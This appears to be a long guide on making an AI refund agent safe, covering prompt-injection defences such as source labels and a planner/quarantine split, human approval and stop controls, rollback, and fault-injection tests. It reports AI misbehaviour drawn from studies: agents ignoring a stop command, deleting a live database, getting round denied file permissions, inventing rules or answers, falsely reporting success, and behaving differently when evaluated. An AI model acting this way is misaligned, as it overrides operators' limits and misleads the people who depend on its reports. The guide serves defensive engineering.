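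The shop could run the same check on its refund agent by rotating customers' names through 200 old complaints and comparing how often the agent grants a refund for each kind of name. If customers with some kinds of name get fewer refunds for identical complaints, the shop has a serious problem that it would be unlikely to find by reading the agent's reasons.

A model's written reasoning can also contain things that have no source. Before launch, Barton and colleagues found that 57% of their agents' decisions to sell cited invented rules, such as "Rule A". The written reasoning may well have affected the sales, because the model generates its action after the reasoning and with that text as input. An investigator who took the reasoning at face value would search for a rule that didn't exist. Barton and colleagues reduced the rate of invented rules to 3%, partly by telling the agents that earlier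 decisions weren't precedents.

An explanation the model gives after an incident is weaker still. When someone asks the agent why it paid for the lamp, the software sends the model the old conversation with the new question at the end, and the model generates a plausible reply without any record of its earlier computation. The PocketOS agent's "confession" was text of this kind. The shop can test this by editing a copy of a trace to show a refusal instead of a refund, then asking the model why it refused. If the model gives a fluent reason for something it never did, the shop has reason to doubt its other explanations too.

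Explanations are still worth saving as leads. If an explanation mentions a manager's approval, the investigator can look for that claim in the context and test whether it influenced the output. If the explanation mentions only the order record, the investigator still can't rule out that the customer's message influenced the output.

### Limiting which sources can fill an argument

Provenance can also prevent a bad tool call. If every value carries a label showing its source, the policy check can reject a sensitive argument from an untrusted source, however the model selected it. ToolFence implements one version of this by fixing the source for each argument.

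CaMeL is a well-known system that applies this tracing to a whole agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes its two models. A planning model writes a short program that determines which tools to call and in what order. A quarantined model extracts values from untrusted material, such as emails, but can't influence the program's steps. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that the planner works only from the user's trusted request, the quarantined model has no tools, and the interpreter that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks it against a policy before every tool call. If an attacker plants a different recipient's address in a document, the address keeps its untrusted label and the interpreter can refuse to send anything there.

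With two models, the label no longer has to cover the whole context. The planner never receives the email, so nothing in the email can have affected the plan.

CaMeL trusts the user's request, which the shop can't do. Its developers would have to write the plan themselves as fixed code, and the model that reads complaints would have no tools and return only an order number and a reason. The policy could then be:

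| Argument | Sources the check accepts |
|---|---|
| Amount | The price in the order record |
| Card | The original card in the order record |
| Order number | The customer's message, if the order belongs to the logged-in customer |
| Reason | The model's choice from a fixed list |

A false claim in the message can't change the amount, but it could still lead the model to choose "arrived_broken" for a lamp that works, because source labels restrict where a value may come from but don't check whether it is true.

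These restrictions interfere with legitimate tasks that need a value from an untrusted source. An assistant asked to pay an emailed invoice, for example, has to get the account number from the email. The system must then refuse, ask a person or accept the risk. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL achieves comparable task performance with almost no successful attacks on AgentDojo. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the loss in performance "comparatively modest" and says it should shrink as models get better at planning. Neither gives a number. Similar restrictions in Palumbo and colleagues' FORGE lowered the task completion rate on the same benchmark by about 21 percentage points when nobody was attacking.

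The refund agent should lose much less, because the shop already has the amount and the card in its own database. The main exceptions would be refunds to customers whose original card has expired or whose bank account has closed. These customers have to supply new payment details, which the check can't accept from a message, so staff would handle their refunds.

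## Approval, stopping and reversal by human operators

The rules described so far refer some refunds to the shop's staff, including those above $200 and those where the customer's original card has expired. Staff must also be able to stop the agent and undo its actions.

### What the reviewer sees

Suppose a customer wants $340 back for a cracked glass table. The reviewer's screen might show:

```
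Refund R-8907, order A-5640                     approval expires 10:34
Amount         $340.00, the full price paid (order record)
Paid to        card ending 4417, the card used for the order
Customer says  "The glass was cracked when I opened the box."
Evidence       photograph; delivered 1 Oct (carrier); policy version 12
Effect         $340 leaves the shop's account and the order closes
To reverse     ask the customer to repay; the shop cannot recall the money
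```

Ordinary code should fill in this screen from the shop's records. If the model wrote it, an instruction planted in the complaint could affect what the reviewer reads. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar precaution in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In auto mode, a second model decides whether riskier actions may go ahead. Anthropic hides the agent's prose from that model because it could contain persuasive excuses for a dangerous action.

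Reviewers can't easily judge an approval request that shows only a technical command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed the command but not its effect. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains.

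The approval should cover only the action on the screen. When the reviewer clicks, the code saves the order, amount, card and customer, along with an expiry time. Just before paying, it checks them again:

```
approval = approvals.find(refund.id)
if approval is missing, used or expired:          refuse
if approval.details != refund.details:            refuse
if the policy check no longer passes:             refuse
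mark the approval as used, then pay
```

The policy check has to run again because a colleague may have refunded the same order by phone in the meantime.

Without these conditions, an approval can lead to actions that nobody agreed to. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one developer reported that the agent did something different from what they expected when they approved the action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its automatic checker detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission.

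Refusals need a clear scope too, and Salerno and colleagues suggest letting people specify whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. If the reviewer rejects the $340 refund and the code blocks only that request, the agent could submit two partial refunds of $170, each below the limit for automatic payment. A refusal should therefore block all automatic refunds on the order.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs approval. If a shop's agent requests approval for a payment and nobody answers before the request expires, the shop shouldn't pay.

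### How much work review takes

Reviewing 2,000 refunds a day at two minutes each takes 4,000 minutes, or about 67 hours. If each employee can review for six hours a shift, the shop needs 11 or 12 of them on duty every day. Reviewing only the 5% that look riskiest, or 100 refunds, takes about 3.3 hours.

A shop could instead ask one person to approve all 2,000 in an eight-hour shift, which allows 14 seconds for each. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which people worked faster than that. Participants who had to approve every action by a simulated assistant spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 requests, or about eight seconds each, and approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the assistant's assigned task.

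Selective review takes far less time than reviewing every action, but it can catch only the mistakes that reach the reviewer. Suppose 20 of a day's refunds are wrong, and reviewers see only the riskiest 5% of refunds, which include 12 of the wrong ones. If they catch three quarters of those 12, they stop 9, and the other 11 wrong refunds go out.

The score used to pick the riskiest refunds is most likely to miss new problems, because the shop will have built it from old ones. A customer who discovers that small claims never reach a person can keep making them. If a language model calculates the score from the complaint, the text that misled the agent may also distort the score.

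To find errors the score misses, staff can also review a random 20 of the other 1,900 refunds each day, which takes 40 minutes. If 8 of the 1,900 are wrong, they would find one about every 12 days. The sample would reveal a sudden large problem quickly but a small one only slowly.

### How carefully people review

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests, while an earlier Anthropic post reported 93%. Most requests are probably harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve most of them. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work. They may read more closely when a question is rarer and concerns the whole task, though people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

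Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default in its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose database is at risk. The 13.6% rate is probably too low for someone protecting their own work. The decline over a session is more relevant to the shop, whose reviewers would see 100 requests a day.

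Yan's participants did better, refusing 60% of the actions that went beyond the task. They saw only 18 requests, written in plain language and including the data, recipient or amount involved. But the two experiments differ in so many ways that we can't tell how much the wording helped.

Another of Yan's results suggests that people may not review more carefully when they get fewer requests. A second group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. The group felt just as much in control as people who reviewed every action individually, but stopped only 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for those people.

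Setting the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. That is only a guess, and the group had 35 people, some of whom Yan recruited later without random assignment. Still, the shop shouldn't assume that cutting the queue from 2,000 refunds to 100 will by itself make reviewers attentive.

People describe their own approval habits more favorably. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

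Experience also seems to change how people supervise an agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study from February 2026, in which new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They appear to be replacing approval with monitoring, which works only for actions they can stop or reverse in time.

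Reviewers can also have automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's recommendation instead of judging the case. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers and testing them on cases with known answers. The shop could add two fake refunds to each day's 100, with code that blocks their payment. After a month it would have 60 results, enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches nine in ten from one who catches half.

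### Reviewing everything or only some actions

The best reason to have a person approve every action is that people can find facts the software doesn't have, for example by studying the photograph of the lamp or phoning the customer. Automatic checkers also miss things. In Anthropic's earlier test, the checker let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Even after its later results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

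One advantage of automatic checks with selective review is that software doesn't get tired. Adding a tired person behind a good check may provide almost no extra protection. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the checker missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of those. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because a model graded the sessions and people may choose manual approval for different kinds of work.

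An operator can choose between the two by finding out:

- whether the reviewer can see or discover anything that the check can't
- how many planted errors reviewers catch at the planned workload
- how long the action can wait
- whether anyone can reverse it
- whether review costs more than the mistakes it prevents.

The shop can calculate which refunds are worth reviewing. If reviewers cost $25 an hour, a two-minute review costs about 83 cents. If 1% of refunds are wrong, an average $60 refund has an expected loss of 60 cents, so reviewing it costs more than it could save even if the reviewer never made a mistake. At the same error rate, review pays for itself on refunds above about $83 if reviewers catch every mistake, or above about $167 if they catch only half.

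The shop's $200 threshold therefore looks reasonable. Reviewing the 60 or so requests a day that exceed it would take two hours, leaving 40 places in the daily queue for smaller refunds with high risk scores. This calculation doesn't suit actions that could injure someone or reveal an address, because the shop can't treat those harms as a few cents of expected loss.

### Stopping the agent

Telling an agent to stop isn't a reliable way to stop it. Yan recounts how a safety researcher's agent began deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop. An instruction to stop is only more text in the model's context, so the operator needs a control that works whatever the model produces.

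Shutting down the model's process may not stop actions it has already set in motion either. Suppose 37 refunds have passed the policy check and are waiting in the payment service's queue when an employee shuts the model down. The payment service is a separate program, so it keeps sending them. At 50 an hour, this would take another 44 minutes and could cost up to $7,400. Scheduled retries and other programs that the agent started could also keep running.

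The shop should stop things in this order:

1. **Block new actions.** The payment service checks a switch before every payment, and an employee turns it off. New requests go to staff.
2. **Revoke credentials.** An engineer cancels the agent's access to the payment service and the order database. Some tokens remain valid until they expire, which is another reason to check the switch every time.
3. **Cancel queued work.** The engineer marks waiting refunds, scheduled retries and unused approvals as cancelled. Deleting them would destroy evidence.
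4. **Deal with actions in progress.** For each refund that the service has sent but not confirmed, staff look up its number with the payment company, as the code does after a crash.
5. **Preserve evidence.** Somebody copies the traces, the queue and the current settings, suspends routine deletion, and only then restarts anything.

This order changes if a thief has copied the shop's payment key. The switch won't help then, because the thief can contact the payment company directly. The shop has to revoke the key first, even though this also stops staff from issuing refunds.

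Some stops should happen automatically. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code's auto mode returns decisions to the user, or ends the process if no user is present. The shop could turn off the switch after an unusual number of refused calls, or when refunds reach the hourly limit.

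A false alarm that stops refunds for an hour delays about 83 customers and costs the shop little money, so the shop can use a sensitive alarm. (Stopping a trading program is harder, because its open positions can keep losing money.) Any employee on duty should be allowed to stop the agent, but restarting it should require permission from someone more senior.

### Reversing what it did

A *rollback* undoes a reversible action, and a *compensating action* offsets one that is only compensable.

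| What the agent did | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Marked an order as returned | Restore the earlier value from the trace | Nothing, if nobody has used the wrong value |
| Paid a mistaken refund | Charge the customer again or ask for repayment | Staff time, lost goodwill and probably some of the money |
| Emailed a false promise | Send a correction | The customer has read the promise |
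| Saved a false note about a customer | Delete it and any notes based on it | Decisions the agent made while the note existed |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend preparing to return the agent itself to an earlier version. Doing so prevents further errors of the same kind but does not reverse any of the errors in the table.

Restoring the whole database can make things worse. If the shop discovers a problem at 3 p.m. and restores a copy from 1 p.m., it loses two hours of valid orders. It also loses the record of refunds sent in that time, so the agent could pay them again. It is usually better to correct the affected orders one at a time using their traces, and to restore the whole database only if the damage is too widespread for that.

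Compensating actions can also go wrong. A program that charges 24 customers to recover mistaken refunds might charge some of them twice or include people who were entitled to their refunds. It therefore needs the same limits and idempotency keys as the refunds. An employee should approve the list of customers, and the agent that made the mistakes shouldn't make the charges.

Backups help only if the original fault can't destroy them. PocketOS's agent held a token that could delete the live database, and when the database was deleted, the backups on the same volume were lost too. At the shop, a separate account should own the backups, and no credential used by the agent or the shop's servers should be able to delete or overwrite them. The backup system can copy the data out through a read-only login to the database, so the database server never needs a password for the backups. Hourly backups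 would limit the loss to about 83 requests, if somebody on duty knows how to restore them.

### A timed drill

The World Economic Forum advises operators to test that they can pause the agent, revoke its access and reverse its work. It also asks them to assign certain roles, including an operations owner, who supervises the live agent and coordinates the response to incidents, and a risk owner, who approves how much authority the agent has. These owners should agree beforehand who decides if they disagree during an incident.

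The shop can run the drill on a copy of its system connected to a simulated payment company. Without warning the others, a drill leader makes the copy issue wrongful $200 refunds. With invented times, the record might be:

| Time | Event | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The first wrongful refund goes out | Drill leader |
| 10:18 | An employee sees the alarm and confirms the problem | Support employee on duty |
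| 10:21 | The operations owner blocks new refunds | Operations owner |
| 10:29 | The engineer cancels the last queued refund and confirms that payments have stopped | Engineer |
| 11:45 | The log matches the payment company's list, and the list of customers to contact is complete | Finance employee |
| 12:30 | The risk owner approves a restart with the fault fixed | Risk owner |

Detection took 18 minutes, from the first wrongful refund until an employee confirmed the problem. Containment took another 11 minutes, until payments stopped. Recovery, from then until the restart, took two hours and one minute. At a steady 50 refunds an hour, about 24 wrongful refunds would have gone out in the first 29 minutes, costing about $4,800. If the hourly limit allowed all 50 in a burst, the loss could have reached $10,000.

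The shop should repeat the drill at night, and with the operations owner unreachable. In one version, staff should shut down only the model and check whether payments continue. In another, the person on duty should restore a backup using only the instructions and passwords they would have in a real emergency.

The $20,000 maximum loss is based on the assumption that the shop would detect a problem within two hours. A drill with rapid $200 refunds tests that assumption. If nobody answers the alarm for three hours on a Sunday night, the maximum is at least $30,000, and the shop has to lower a limit or pay someone to be available. The drill doesn't measure how long the shop would take to notice an occasional wrong $60 refund, which sets off no alarm.

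## Testing what happens when a part fails

A drill tests how people respond when the agent makes wrong payments. The shop also has to test what the agent does when something it depends on fails, such as the payment company, the order database or the log. *Fault injection* means causing such a failure on purpose and observing the result. The practice grew out of Netflix's deliberate disruption of its own live systems, but its use on agents is fairly new. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares itself with six earlier benchmarks and reports that five injected no faults and the other did so only partly.

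### The procedure

1. List every component on the action path, including easily forgotten ones such as the queue and the program library that sends requests.
2. Write down the safe response to each component's failure before testing it.
3. Cause the failure on a copy of the system, and confirm that it happened.
4. Inspect the outside state, meaning the payment company's list, the order database and the mail server.
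5. Repair whatever went wrong.
6. Run the same fault again, then the other tests.

A test in which the fault never happened can look like a pass. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran 2,100 tests meant to break a tool, but in 118 the agent never made the call they had planned to break. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, couldn't interpret 500 trials on each of two computers because no record showed that a response had gone missing or arrived late. Xu had to run a new set with better records.

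The agent's own report of success is not a reliable test result. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, found that agents reported the task as completed in 90% of episodes where they had duplicated an action. Another language model isn't a reliable judge either, unless it has a correct answer to compare with. Kaynar and colleagues found that two models agreed 67% of the time when classifying how runs had gone, but 94% of the time when comparing each final answer with the known correct one. The shop doesn't need a model to judge the result because it can count payments.

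The last step matters because a repair can make things worse. Li added a safeguard that checked whether an action had already happened before repeating it, and told the model about the safeguard. GPT-6 Sol then asked a human for help less often. In tests where the original request was still in progress and the check couldn't detect it, the model's duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. *AgentCheck* (2026) presents a tool that lets developers replay the same fault on their own agent after a repair.

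### Nine faults and the safe response to each

| Fault | How to cause it | Expected response | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed output | Cut the model's output off halfway | Reject it, allow two more attempts, then refer the request to staff | No request reaches the payment company, and the log contains the rejected text |
| Stale or contradictory data | Show the model the order as it was before a colleague sent a replacement | The policy check reads the current order and refuses | No payment |
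| Missing permission | Remove the agent's access to orders | Stop and refer the request to staff | No payment, no changed permissions and no use of another credential |
| Tool error | Discard the payment company's response | Look up the refund, and retry only with the same idempotency key | Exactly one payment |
| Partial completion | Stop the process after the payment but before it updates the order | Finish the remaining steps | One payment, one updated order and one email |
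| Hostile text | Put a fake manager's approval in a complaint, then in a delivery note | Apply the usual rules | No payment that the rules forbid |
| Lost memory | Delete the saved conversation halfway through a case | Rebuild the facts from the shop's records | No repeated refund and no invented promise |
| Unavailable log | Make the log reject new records | Stop sending refunds and alert staff | No new payments until the log works |
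| Unavailable approver | Leave a $340 request unanswered until it expires | Leave it unpaid and pass it to a deputy | No payment, and the request is in the deputy's queue |

For contradictory data, the tester should also record whether the correct fact reached the agent before it acted. *SSCBench* (2026) notes that two runs can have the same fault and outcome even though only one agent received information that contradicted the error. A run in which the agent ignored a correction reveals a different problem from one in which no correction arrived.

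The pass condition for missing permissions is strict because some agents are good at getting around denied access. Kaynar and colleagues normally prevented agents from changing a file's permissions. When they lifted that restriction, DeepSeek-V4's success on files it wasn't allowed to read rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. They count this as recovery, which is reasonable for their tasks, but at the shop it would be a serious failure. The PocketOS deletion began similarly, when an agent tried to fix a credential problem by itself.

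Faults can also occur together. The nine rows give 36 pairs of faults, and the shop should at least test a lost payment response while the log is unavailable.

### How often agents recover

Kaynar and colleagues gave four agents 30 tasks that used real files, a real database and an imitation web server, and injected nine types of fault. They compared each final answer with the correct one.

| Model | Wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact | Reported a failure or gave no result | Correct despite the fault |
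|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

None of these models was among the strongest available, so the rates may be too pessimistic for a new system. The differences between faults are more useful. When a tool refused access to a file, agents reported the failure or gave no result in 78.1% of runs and made something up in 15.3%. When a tool returned only part of the data without an error, agents gave a false answer in 38.3% of runs. For example, one agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

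Kaynar and colleagues also added an instruction to report missing data and never invent values. It reduced false answers overall from 17.3% to 13.7%, but with partial data the rate rose from 38% to 40%. That makes sense, because an agent can't report a gap it hasn't detected. The shop can have its order look-up return the total number of records that exist along with the records, so that ordinary code can reject an incomplete result before the model receives it.

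A larger model isn't a substitute for such checks, at least in the one model family tested in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo and Owotogbe, 2026). The experiment had 1,350 cells, covering two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss model and three kinds of agent software. Faults reduced the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model kept no more of its fault-free score than the smaller one. Many of the faults were permanent, so the drop is probably larger than an operator would see during ordinary failures.

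### A refund whose confirmation gets lost

Suppose a customer bought two $60 lamps in one order and one arrived broken. The shop owes $60 of the $120. The payment company pays it, but its response never arrives:

```
10:02:00  shop sends a $60 refund for order A-5733
10:02:01  payment company pays $60
10:02:02  the response is lost
10:02:32  shop's code stops waiting and returns "timed out" to the model
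10:02:40  agent requests the same refund again
```

The policy check may not catch the second request. If the shop's code marks an order as refunded only after a confirmation, the order still looks unrefunded at 10:02:40. The payment company might refuse to return more than the customer originally paid, but two refunds of $60 come to exactly $120. What happens next depends on the idempotency key:

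| Key on the first request | Key on the retry | Payments | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2 | $120 |
| R-9014 | R-9014 | 1 | $60 |
| R-9014-a | R-9014-b | 2 | $120 |

When both requests carry the key R-9014, the payment company recognises the repeat and returns the result of the first refund. If each attempt has a new key, the company cannot tell that the requests are for the same refund, so the keys do not protect the shop from issuing it twice.

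Li measured how often agents' retries cause duplicate actions. The experiment covered 25,930 episodes with nine models, six simulated services and twelve fault modes, and it counted every action the services carried out. None of the 432 retries that reused a delayed request's original key caused a duplicate. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1", and both retries caused duplicates. In another 56 cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those retries caused duplicates.

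The model shouldn't choose the key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key after a timeout, and some prompts also showed an invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. The prompts covered only four software tasks, so the exact rates mean little for refunds, but the shop can avoid the problem by leaving the key out of the model's tool. The shop's payment service can create one refund number, save it before the first attempt and attach it to every retry.

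Code can get this wrong too. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and the current time period. If the code recalculates the key for each attempt, a retry gets a new key when the time period has changed or when the contents include a reason that the model has reworded.

The connection may not require a key. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found that a protocol called ACP requires a key on its ordinary web interface but makes it optional when an agent connects through the Model Context Protocol. The shop should therefore run this test through the connection its agent will use.

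### When the payment company doesn't accept keys

Without keys, looking up the refund before retrying doesn't always prevent a double payment. As in recovery after a crash, the look-up can miss a request that is still in progress. If the agent then retries, both payments go through.

Li proves that no amount of checking can reliably distinguish a lost request, which will never take effect, from a slow one unless there is a known limit on how long a request can take. Every look-up gives the same result in both cases until the slow request takes effect. Any procedure that eventually retries a lost request will therefore also retry a sufficiently slow one and pay twice.

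The experiment shows how much this matters. For four models, the duplicate rates were:

| What happened to the first request | Keys accepted by only some tools | Keys accepted by every tool |
|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the response was lost | 9% | 4% |
| It took effect 90 seconds later | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 7% |

Waiting helps if the delay is short and predictable. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that waited 120 seconds before checking got each action done exactly once in 99% of episodes. With delays between 40 seconds and two hours, even software that waited an hour did so in only 84%.

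An out-of-date look-up can be worse than none. Strong models duplicated 31% of actions when the look-up lagged behind, but 13% when there was no look-up, because they then usually asked a human. Automatic retries by software libraries reduced the share of episodes in which each action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. The model isn't involved in these retries, so a trace of its tool calls might show one request when the library sent three.

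### Finding out whether the money moved

A shop can prevent a second payment and still not know whether the first one went through. Xu tested these problems separately by replaying 96 saved model outputs through several versions of the software that executes tool calls, with 7,513 trials on each of two computers. The simpler versions repeated an action in 117 of 200 crash and replay trials, and the full version never did. When Xu turned off only the step that looks up the outcome after a crash, there were still no duplicates, but the software couldn't determine what had happened in any of the 100 trials where the crash came just after the action. A shop in that position might tell a customer that a refund had failed when the money was already on its way.

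The fault test should therefore require both a single payment and a correct record of it within, say, ten minutes. Xu's full version recovered in about a second on one computer and in less on the other. It was much slower in normal operation, but even the slower machine handled about three actions a second, far more than the shop needs.

Xu also found that when a request could change a case only from a specified earlier state, the service rejected repeats because the state had already changed. The shop could do the same where keys aren't available, if its payment company can accept a refund on condition that the order's refunded total is still zero.

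These results come from a single-author preprint, which used 24 constructed cases and a target system that the same research team built. They are good evidence that the mechanisms work as intended, but they don't show how often a real payment company loses a response.

### When failing closed does harm

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents stop by default and refer uncertain cases to a person. This is usually right for payments, but it can leave actions unresolved. Xu's software did not treat an action as finished until it had saved evidence of it. When Xu blocked it from saving that evidence, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

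Refused requests also build up. If the shop normally grants 1,200 automatic refunds a day and its log fails for a weekend, 2,400 customers are waiting on Monday. The $4,000 hourly limit allows only about 16 average-sized refunds an hour beyond the 50 or so new ones, so the agent would need about six days to clear the queue. The shop needs a plan for this, such as letting the risk owner raise the limit for a day while extra staff check samples.

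Some actions can't wait. Suppose the agent can also hold parcels that haven't left the warehouse, and a customer writes that a lamp caught fire. If the code refuses to act because the log is down, the warehouse will keep shipping lamps of the same model.

A *safe fallback* is a smaller action, chosen in advance, that the system takes when it can't complete its normal checks. To choose one, the shop should estimate how long a person would take to respond, then compare the harm from doing nothing in that time with the harm from acting wrongly. Here the fallback could be to hold parcels containing that lamp for 12 hours and phone the manager. The hold would delay some deliveries if the report is false, but it could prevent a fire if the report is true.

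The fallback should meet several conditions:

- Somebody can reverse it.
- Fixed code carries it out, without using the component that failed.
- It has a limit and an end time, so that a prankster can't stop all deliveries by reporting fires.
- It leaves a record in a second place and alerts a named person.

The shop then has to test the fallback by causing the failure it is meant to handle. A backup log on the same server as the main one would probably fail this test.

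### Singapore's starter kit

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published voluntary guidance on testing in January. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) has three steps:

1. Identify the relevant risks, and set a pass mark for each before testing.
2. Test the whole application's output, then its components.
3. Analyse the results, and decide what to fix.

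Setting the pass mark before testing makes it harder to lower the standard after a bad result. Some risks get a "hard gate", a threshold that the application must meet regardless of its other scores. The shop could allow a few clumsy replies, for example, but no duplicate payments and no refunds to another customer's card.

IMDA warns that a correct output can hide a fault, as when an application retrieves irrelevant documents but still gives the right answer. At the shop, the payment company's limit on total refunds could block a duplicate refund and hide that the shop's key hadn't worked. IMDA suggests testing a component by itself, or removing one at a time to see how the whole system changes. The shop could switch off that limit in the simulated payment company and run the duplicate test again.

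The kit is less useful for systems that act. It covers applications that generate text and addresses five risks: inaccuracy, bias in decisions, undesirable content, leaked data and manipulative prompts. In one example, a shop's chatbot answers a question about the refund policy for a television, and the tester checks the answer. An agent could give a correct answer and still pay the refund twice. According to the kit, a filter can check an agent's tool calls before they run, but the five risks don't include lost responses, half-finished jobs or failed recovery. IMDA acknowledges that agents raise new concerns, and intends the kit to complement ordinary software testing.

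One of its footnotes also understates how many prompts are needed to detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. It gives roughly 10,000, but a tester would need about 92,000 to be that confident of seeing at least one failure.

### Simulated tools and live services

A simulated service follows whatever rules its author gave it. In Li's simulation, repeating a refund had no extra effect, so the results for charges are a better guide to the duplicate problem. In RetryBench, Liu and colleagues told models that keys lasted 24 hours, but the simulation never made one expire. A real payment company may delete a key after a fixed period, so the key could be gone by the time a shop retries a refund after a weekend.

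The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that models may behave differently during an evaluation, and that current evaluations only partly capture live conditions. The shop can make its tests harder for the agent to recognise by using the live prompt and tools, with realistic names and order numbers. It can also compare the agent's tool calls in tests with those in later live traces. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the test results.

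This problem affects the model much more than the code around it. A payment service that attaches the same key to every retry does so whether or not the model has recognised a test. This is another reason to put the important protections in ordinary code, where a passed test is better evidence of later behaviour.

Before release, the shop should repeat the lost-response test with the real payment company, using small refunds on purchases made with the shop's own card. A small program between the shop and the payment company can let the request through and discard the response without disrupting the company's service. Staff then trigger a retry and check the payment company's list for a second refund. They should retry again after the company's stated expiry time for keys has passed. If that retry causes a second refund, the code has to stop retrying old refunds automatically and send them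 to staff.

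## Measuring how often the system fails and raising its limits in stages

Fault tests show how the refund agent behaves when something breaks. The shop also has to know how often the agent makes mistakes when everything is working, because that rate determines how much the shop can safely let it refund without review.

### What to count

Suppose the shop tests the agent on 1,000 requests, with four tool calls for each, and 20 of the calls are wrong, all in different requests. It could report three different failure rates:

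| Unit | Result | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Call | 20 of 4,000 calls wrong | 0.5% |
| Action | 6 of 600 payments wrong | 1% |
| Completed request | 6 customers wrongly paid and 14 wrongly refused, out of 1,000 | 2% |

The shop should use the last figure, because it reflects what happens to customers, even though a supplier could truthfully advertise the first. The shop should also count wrong payments and wrong refusals separately. A sensible definition of a "wrong" decision is one that a careful employee with the same information would not have made, so a lie that would have fooled the employee too doesn't count against the agent.

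Not every uncompleted request is a failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between completing a task, completing it within the rules, and stopping safely. An agent that passes a confusing complaint to staff has stopped safely.

Frequency and severity also need separate figures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* calculates risk by multiplying how often an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of its violations. It leaves the result out of its overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1% would still have a good average. In its customer-service tests, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that financial firms use pass-or-fail "floors",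 which work like IMDA's hard gates.

### How errors add up over several steps

If an agent has to get 20 steps right, and each succeeds 99% of the time independently of the others, the chance that all 20 succeed is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

So 18% of tasks contain at least one error. At 69 steps, the chance of a perfect run falls below half. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody repairs them, and changing either assumption changes the answer a lot:

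| Assumption, with an average error rate of 1% per step | Tasks that end correctly |
|---|---|
| Errors are independent and permanent | 82% |
| A check repairs half of the errors | 90% |
| A check repairs nine in ten errors | 98% |
| All the errors fall in the same 1% of tasks | 99% |

In the last row, the agent gets every step wrong in a few tasks and makes no mistakes in the rest. Correlated errors can therefore make failures rarer but worse. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, calls independent errors a useful starting assumption rather than an established law. It concludes that long runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong.

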